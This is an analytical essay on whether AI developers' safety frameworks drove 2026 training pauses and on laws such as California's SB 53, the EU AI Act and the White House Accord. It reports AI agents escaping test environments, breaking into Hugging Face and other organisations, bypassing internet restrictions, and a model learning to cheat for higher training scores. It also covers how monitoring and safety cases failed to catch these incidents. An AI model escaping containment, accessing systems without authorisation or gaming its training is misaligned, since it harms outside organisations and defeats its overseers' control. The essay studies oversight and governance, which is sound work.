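The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changed its assessment of the risks. A post titled *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that the company was late with this. Whether it was late depends on when Anthropic first deployed the model.

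In the comments on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one reader objected to treating the footnote as proof that the policy had failed to control the release. The reader argued that Anthropic might have meant only that the model posed a specific danger outside the policy's main concern, which is very powerful general intelligence. This reading fits the system card, where Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe low. But it also means that the policy did not cover the danger that led Anthropic to hold back its best model.

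According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic made a large sacrifice for safety that its framework did not require, so a sacrifice alone does not show that a framework caused a decision. Anthropic also had ordinary reasons to be careful, since criminals using its model to break into common browsers could have led to lawsuits and government intervention.

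### The break-in at Hugging Face and the two-week pause

In July, agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI says it immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It examined each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

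The framework did not clearly require any of this. OpenAI must have certain safeguards before it releases a model rated High, but that requirement did not apply to a test, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. Outsiders cannot tell whether the disputed clause on large-scale internal use covered the test.

On 18 August, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the break-in and the evidence that Astra might be Critical. Its post did not date the two-week pause, so readers could not tell which reason came first. In September, OpenAI said the pause had followed the break-in and was meant to make its training systems more secure. The possible Critical rating better explains other measures, including the hold on the largest training run until 28 August. OpenAI would very probably have paused some training even without a framework, because its agents had just attacked another company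 and it needed to prevent another attack.

### The model OpenAI had not monitored

OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. It had concentrated its monitoring on its most advanced training runs and on staff use of its most advanced models. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

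This mistake exposes a weakness in if-then commitments. If a company underestimates what a model can do, it leaves the safeguard off and may first learn of the ability from the harm that the safeguard could have prevented.

After the break-in, OpenAI adopted a broader rule and now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule depends on a model's overall ability, so OpenAI no longer has to recognise a specific danger before it starts monitoring.

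OpenAI later ran the recorded activity from July through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today. This suggests that monitoring could have prevented the break-in. But OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it ran this test, so the incident was easier to catch than a new one would be.

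### Anthropic's pauses after its own incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,000 test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that it had found Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests.

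Anthropic stopped outside organisations from testing the hacking ability of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A training environment is a set of tasks, tools and scoring rules in which a model learns by trial and error. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of this training, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better filter.

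In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed these pauses to the incidents and cited no clause of its policy. The incidents alone were reason enough to pause, because they had shown that the company relied mostly on one layer of protection, the correct configuration of the test environment, which an outside testing company had got wrong.

Both companies had missed dangers in their own tests. Anthropic monitored how its staff used agents, but for most tests it only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. It also admits that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". In the summer of 2026, the danger came from the tests meant to show whether a model was dangerous, partly because the companies had switched off the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability.

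The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* judges that Anthropic's training pauses were probably smaller than OpenAI's, although Anthropic did not say how much training it had stopped.

### OpenAI's wider pause in September

On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and abandoned the model it was training. It then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested its systems further, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

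In its safety case for this work, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, so OpenAI could no longer rely on the safety case, even though its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes.

The framework gave OpenAI some reason for this pause, because by September OpenAI had rated Astra Critical and had to keep its risks low during development. Once its argument for the safeguards had failed, OpenAI would have had trouble claiming that it still met this requirement. But in the explanation that Business Standard quotes, OpenAI cites the safety case and not the framework, and a company with no framework might also have paused after finding such a gap.

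The September incident also tested one of OpenAI's rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) had reported in August that staff must pause an activity if they cannot clear a serious alert within 30 minutes. A person started reviewing the September alert three minutes after it arrived, but the run did not stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to. Staff were unsure whether to stop it and did so about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was serious enough for the rule to apply, they were about two hours late. OpenAI then stopped far more work than the rule required.

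OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. According to Infocom, a Greek technology site, the company cited the pause as an example of a choice it had made for safety without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. The press connected the pause to a series of incidents, including unauthorised access to government websites. By then, each new incident would have done more damage to OpenAI's reputation, so the company had another reason to stop.

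### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU, the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

The framework arguably required this step. If GPT-6.1 Astra is at least as good at hacking as its predecessor, it is also Critical, and OpenAI is not allowed to release it until the safeguards are sufficient. But OpenAI had not published a limit on how often a model may exceed its instructions, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed an existing standard or OpenAI's leaders became uncomfortable with it.

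The Critical rating alone does not explain the decision, because OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October with the same rating. GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour or greater ability must have made the difference. A framework may still have helped by requiring a review at which researchers could object. But OpenAI's researchers would have had strong reasons to object after a summer of incidents, and an embarrassing failure could have harmed the company more than a late release.

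OpenAI says in a policy statement that it will slow or stop systems it cannot adequately safeguard, "as we have done before and as required". OpenAI is presenting its pauses as part of a consistent approach, but the statement does not show which of them the framework required.

### Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company would start in January instead of November, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. He said no incident had prompted the decision, which was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

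Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

No known clause of the policy required the delay. Version 3.0 requires a delay only in two situations that depend on Anthropic's rivals, and Amodei did not say that either applied. He said the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart.

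However, the policy may have influenced the decision. Strengthening security before training the next model follows Anthropic's recommendation for models that could automate leading research teams. Anthropic thinks it could have such models as soon as early 2027. The delay also resembles the pause Anthropic promised in 2023, although the company delayed voluntarily, nine months after it removed the requirement to pause.

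Nobody outside the company can check the delay because, as Tech Trenches notes, outsiders had not seen the original November date and will not see when training starts. The best evidence that the delay is real is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading. According to the same post, the company told investors in it that it had recently decided to delay pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so Anthropic probably did move the date.

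How much the delay hurt Anthropic is harder to judge. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because rivals are so close behind. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

The delay does not refute the moderate sceptics, even if it was expensive, because the framework is not known to have required it. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

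### Whether frameworks made the pauses possible

Defenders can reply that these questions are too narrow, because a framework may help a company pause even when it doesn't require the pause. Suppose a chemical plant requires staff to shut it down if the pressure passes a limit. One night a pipe bursts while the pressure is normal, and the staff shut the plant down in four minutes. The rule did not require that shutdown, but the staff may have been that fast only because they had practised following it. Similarly, a framework may give a company the staff, tests and habits it needs to pause when something unexpected happens.

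Karnofsky, who wanted companies to improve their practices by using them, suggested in 2024 that critics focus less on the frameworks' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise them and whether they settle the questions they leave open. OpenAI expanded its monitoring within weeks of the break-in, which fits his approach. But it discovered the fault because its agents had attacked another company, and by early December it still had not revised the framework itself.

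The September safety case supports the reply better. OpenAI had written down what had to be true for the work to be safe, so when one assumption failed, staff could see that other work relying on it might be unsafe too. Without a written argument, the company might have fixed that one gap and continued the other work.

Anthropic also slowed some work before the incidents involving its models came to light. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing that the model was learning to cheat for higher scores. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than its staff could check. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and put those back into use only after fixing them. The same month, the company began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy,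 and teams had to meet strict conditions before returning to their normal work.

These are the habits defenders describe, but Anthropic does not credit its framework with them. It says its tools for detecting cheating came from its experience with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose cheating it noticed only late in training. Its security team began the security effort after concluding that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. This effort may even have displaced a goal in the framework, since in May Anthropic postponed a security project on its roadmap so that staff could make ordinary improvements.

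The filters that Anthropic built for ASL-3 might be a more direct link between its policy and its response to the incidents in July. Karnofsky credits those filters to the policy, and experience with them probably helped Anthropic quickly build a similar one after the incidents. The new filter blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has not said whether the same staff or methods were involved.

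In June, OpenAI tightened its controls as its models approached the highest threshold for biology. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (2026) presents this as a precedent for the framework having an effect, but expresses doubt that such restraint will last under commercial pressure.

Records from before an incident would be the best evidence for the defenders. They might show that the people who proposed a pause had been hired to carry out the company's framework, or that staff had rehearsed how to stop a training run. The defenders' case would also be stronger if more pauses began with a routine test, as the one for Astra did, instead of with an intrusion that another company noticed.

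Comparing companies could also help test the reply. If it is right, companies with firmer frameworks should react to similar incidents and disclose them faster. Google reported in September, only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during tests in May. This fits the reply, because Google DeepMind's framework scored well below Anthropic's in the study by Stelling and colleagues. But Meta, whose framework scored about the same as Google DeepMind's, had acknowledged a similar incident by early August. With so few companies to compare, one slow disclosure is weak evidence.

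### Pauses that nobody disclosed

Outsiders know only about the pauses that companies choose to disclose, and often learn of them late. Anthropic did not mention the February rollback or the April freeze until 31 August. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) revealed that the company had paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught.

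A company's public statements can also give the wrong impression during a pause. On 19 August, the day after OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks and had already resumed most of it, so the pause must have started before Axios published the claim. Anthropic may have meant that it did not need a pause as large as OpenAI's, but few readers could have guessed that it had paused any training.

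Unreported cases could support either side. A company might have stopped a dangerous training run because of its framework and seen no reason to announce it. It might also have ignored a warning and kept quiet about that.

Outside researchers with access to internal records could find such cases. Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff, and METR estimated from this that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. With the same kind of access, researchers could establish when a pause began, who proposed it and whether anyone consulted the framework. But Mowshowitz warns that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

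## What changes when the law requires a framework

Since January 2026, California's Attorney General has been able to sue a large AI developer for failing to follow its own safety framework. Rost argued that disclosure achieves little if nobody outside the company can act on it. The new law gives one official that power, but the company still writes the framework and can change it.

### What California's SB 53 requires

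California legislators first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on how to regulate the most advanced models, and SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, follows their report. A California State Assembly committee described SB 53 in its analysis as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It requires a framework only from large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company with an equally powerful model must report serious incidents and tell the truth about its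 risks, but it doesn't have to say in advance how it would handle them.

The framework must deal with catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
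- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

An attack on a power grid seems to fall outside this definition if a criminal directs the model through it step by step, because a human is supervising. The gradual harm that a persuasive chatbot might do also seems to fall outside it.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the dangers of models it uses internally. The law does not set the thresholds or a minimum strength for the safeguards. A company could probably meet the requirement on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses them.

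The company must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, and it needs nobody's approval. It could loosen a safeguard on 1 June, release a model on 2 June and publish the justification on 1 July. Anthropic's own rule is stricter and requires it to publish a new version by the day that version takes effect. The legal duty to justify changes still has some value, because it would probably have made Anthropic explain in 2024 why it was withdrawing its promise to define ASL-4. Anthropic left that withdrawal out of its list of changes.

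| What the company owes | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A report on each new model, with summaries of its risk assessments and of outsiders' part in them | By the model's release | The public |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| A report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the urgent cases |

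A system card counts as the report the law requires for a new model, so releasing a model without one, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would now probably be illegal.

The law requires companies to report only certain incidents, most of which involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face is not known to have caused any of these. OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

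Only the Attorney General can sue. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that needs a framework. A large developer can also be penalized for making a materially false statement about whether it is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law also protects staff who report a violation if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. These employees are among the most likely to notice if their company is ignoring its framework.

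### Who sets the content and who checks

The European Union's AI Act does more to determine what a framework contains. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can meet these duties. It names four dangers that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory still decides what level of risk it will accept. A company that does not sign, such as Meta, must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

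The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance. It can demand documents, test a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. The code also calls for signatories to use independent outside evaluators in most cases. California's law gives no official the power to stop a release.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was originally stricter than California's SB 53. The legislature's version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the act close to SB 53, so companies decide most of what their frameworks say. New York also added an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers.

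Illinois has followed the same model with SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among these state measures and similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, which all focus on making companies implement and publish safety frameworks.

| | Who sets the content | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The company, on ten subjects | The Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
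| European Union | The Act and the code set the duties and the main dangers; the company sets the acceptable level of risk | The AI Office, with outside evaluators in most cases | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York | The company, on a similar list | An office in the state's financial regulator; the Attorney General sues | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

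### Enforcing the company's words or writing the rules

A law that enforces whatever a company wrote in its framework gives the company a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises 60 days of outside testing before each release, while a rival promises "appropriate" testing. The first company releases its next model after 50 days of testing and the rival after five. California could penalise the first company but would struggle to penalise the rival, although the first was far more careful. The first company's lawyers would therefore advise it to remove the 60-day figure from its framework.

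Two things limit a company's incentive to weaken its framework to avoid penalties. First, a large developer must publish a framework that covers all ten subjects, so a court might find that an almost empty one breaks the law. Second, the fine is small. If a pause would cost a company $2 billion, a $1 million fine gives it little reason either to weaken a promise to pause or to keep one. The bigger legal danger may be that a court ruling that the company broke a safety promise would embarrass it and help people sue it for damages.

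A law that sets a framework's content avoids this problem, since a company cannot escape a duty by leaving it out of its own document. But legislators must then describe dangerous abilities and adequate safeguards before the models exist, and they change their texts more slowly than companies do. OpenAI replaced some of its hacking tests within months because they had become too easy for the models. California's legislators recognized this difficulty even for the few figures in SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year from 2027 whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers.

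The EU's code tries to avoid both problems by specifying the dangers and the process but not the test scores. It requires companies to define at least one tier of risk the model has not yet reached, which addresses the vagueness of their highest levels. A company could still describe that tier loosely, so the rule's effect depends largely on how strictly the AI Office reads the description.

### What companies have changed since the laws passed

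Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for the new laws. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and described its RSP as a voluntary policy. OpenAI followed with its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Separate documents let a company put its ambitions in one text and its enforceable duties in another. This may not work, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and a court could decide that the RSP or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also qualifies.

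The separate documents make it harder to tell whether the laws have led companies to promise less. Two months after publishing its compliance framework, Anthropic removed the promise to pause from the RSP and added goals it called nonbinding. That label would help a company worried about being sued for missing a goal. But Anthropic's staff were discussing such a change months before SB 53 passed, so the law probably wasn't the main cause.

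Laws also appear to add content to the frameworks. When Anthropic dropped hacking from the RSP, its compliance framework already covered cyberattacks, which California's definition of catastrophic risk includes. Google, which signed the EU's code, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework two months after the code named that danger. The timing is only suggestive, since Google may already have been planning the threshold. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework a few months before the code appeared, but it agreed to assess harmful manipulation by signing the code.

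SB 53 largely followed existing practice. In its opening findings, the legislature says the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. This fits Karnofsky's observation that policymakers find it easiest to require what companies already do.

### Checking and enforcement in California

Soon after the law passed, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

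*Trust but Verify* (10 November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, is more hopeful about SB 53, which it describes as a way to produce evidence for later policies. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims. The report calls this a critical first step and says California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be. If the state demands a lot of detail, companies will have less room to write vaguely.

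Singer and colleagues also say that California must build its capacity for evaluation, ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well, but not all of them are disinterested.

The text of SB 53 supports ARI's side of this disagreement. The Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but the law does not give it the power to inspect a company or test a model. California has started to fill this gap. In September 2026, it became the first to pass a law for audit standards, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*

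The state's largest case so far began with the break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says his office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information and had strengthened its safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

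California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices.

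Neither of those claims depends on SB 53, and it is unclear whether the state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own framework. A company cannot escape general laws like these by promising less in its framework. But a detailed framework might help the state prove that the company knew about a danger, which would give the company another reason to word it cautiously. As of early December, California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53, including over the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

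A federal law could also override SB 53, and in 2025 President Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state legislation on AI safety.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

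The accord has four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team checks whether the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

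In *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) judge that the accord adds little to what the companies had already promised. Trump called it "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. According to The News International, the congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders.

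The accord goes further on outside checks than SB 53, which only requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors. But if a company copies the accord's promises into its Californian framework, it is legally bound to keep them. SB 53 also requires each framework to explain how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", which might come to include the standards the six companies agree on.

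### The chemical industry's experience

The chemical industry tried a similar voluntary programme. In 1984, a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the main American trade association for chemical makers launched Responsible Care, which required members to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accidents. In its early years, the programme had no outside auditors and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

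King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, reduced pollution. They used the emissions of toxic chemicals that American law required factories to report, weighted by toxicity, and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. Once the programme was running, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

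This comparison is weak because the companies that joined were different from the start. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this by using factories' characteristics from before the programme began to predict which companies would join. They found that membership raised a factory's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar factories outside the programme. But their companion study found that membership made accidents about 69% less likely.

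The difference may be because an accident damages the company's own plant and injures its staff, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, Responsible Care helped companies do what was already in their interest. The moderate sceptics would expect safety frameworks to do the same.

The comparison with Responsible Care works better for the White House Accord, which also has shared principles and no penalties, than for the frameworks. Responsible Care covered well over a hundred companies, so a careless member could go unnoticed, whereas journalists and governments watch each leading AI developer closely. The frameworks also concern rare catastrophes, which have no equivalent of annual emissions figures.

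King and Lenox could do their study only because the law required each factory to publish its emissions. SB 53 will provide much less information. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report on critical incidents, but it will anonymise and combine the data, so researchers will not be able to use the report to compare companies' records.

### Proposals for shared thresholds

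On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits that would apply to all developers, under which any one company would lose less by pausing.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law with five parts. Developers would have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as the risks of releasing them. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to employees'. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors. The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that passed certain thresholds without matching safeguards. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), states could set stricter rules, and companies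 would remain liable for harm even if they had complied with the law.

The last part closely resembles the if-then commitment that Anthropic withdrew from its own policy in February, except that somebody else would enforce it. Lawmakers also wouldn't have to choose between enforcing what the company wrote and writing every rule in advance, because the law could require safeguards to match a model's abilities and let outside testers judge each case. Those testers would need enough expertise and independence to tell a company that it cannot release a finished model.

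The waiting period would be the easiest part to check, because that only requires comparing two dates, not measuring danger. Anthropic plans to try a waiting period voluntarily, but for 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require.

Amodei's outline does not set the thresholds. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico obtained in October, would have blocked only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk, but there they determine what a company must write about, which takes much less precision than deciding whether to block a particular model.

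Some critics want a ban instead. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposes halting AI development entirely, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build such systems first.

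OpenAI's proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* is less specific about the law. Its thresholds would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and on other tests. To pass the first threshold, a company would have to show that it could still monitor its models. Infocom points out that OpenAI does not say who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

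A legal limit based on perplexity would not require anyone to predict which dangerous ability will appear next. But like computing power, perplexity is only an indirect guide to danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it calculated them on internal code that outsiders cannot check. Before perplexity could serve as a legal limit, the companies would have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on and let someone else run the test.
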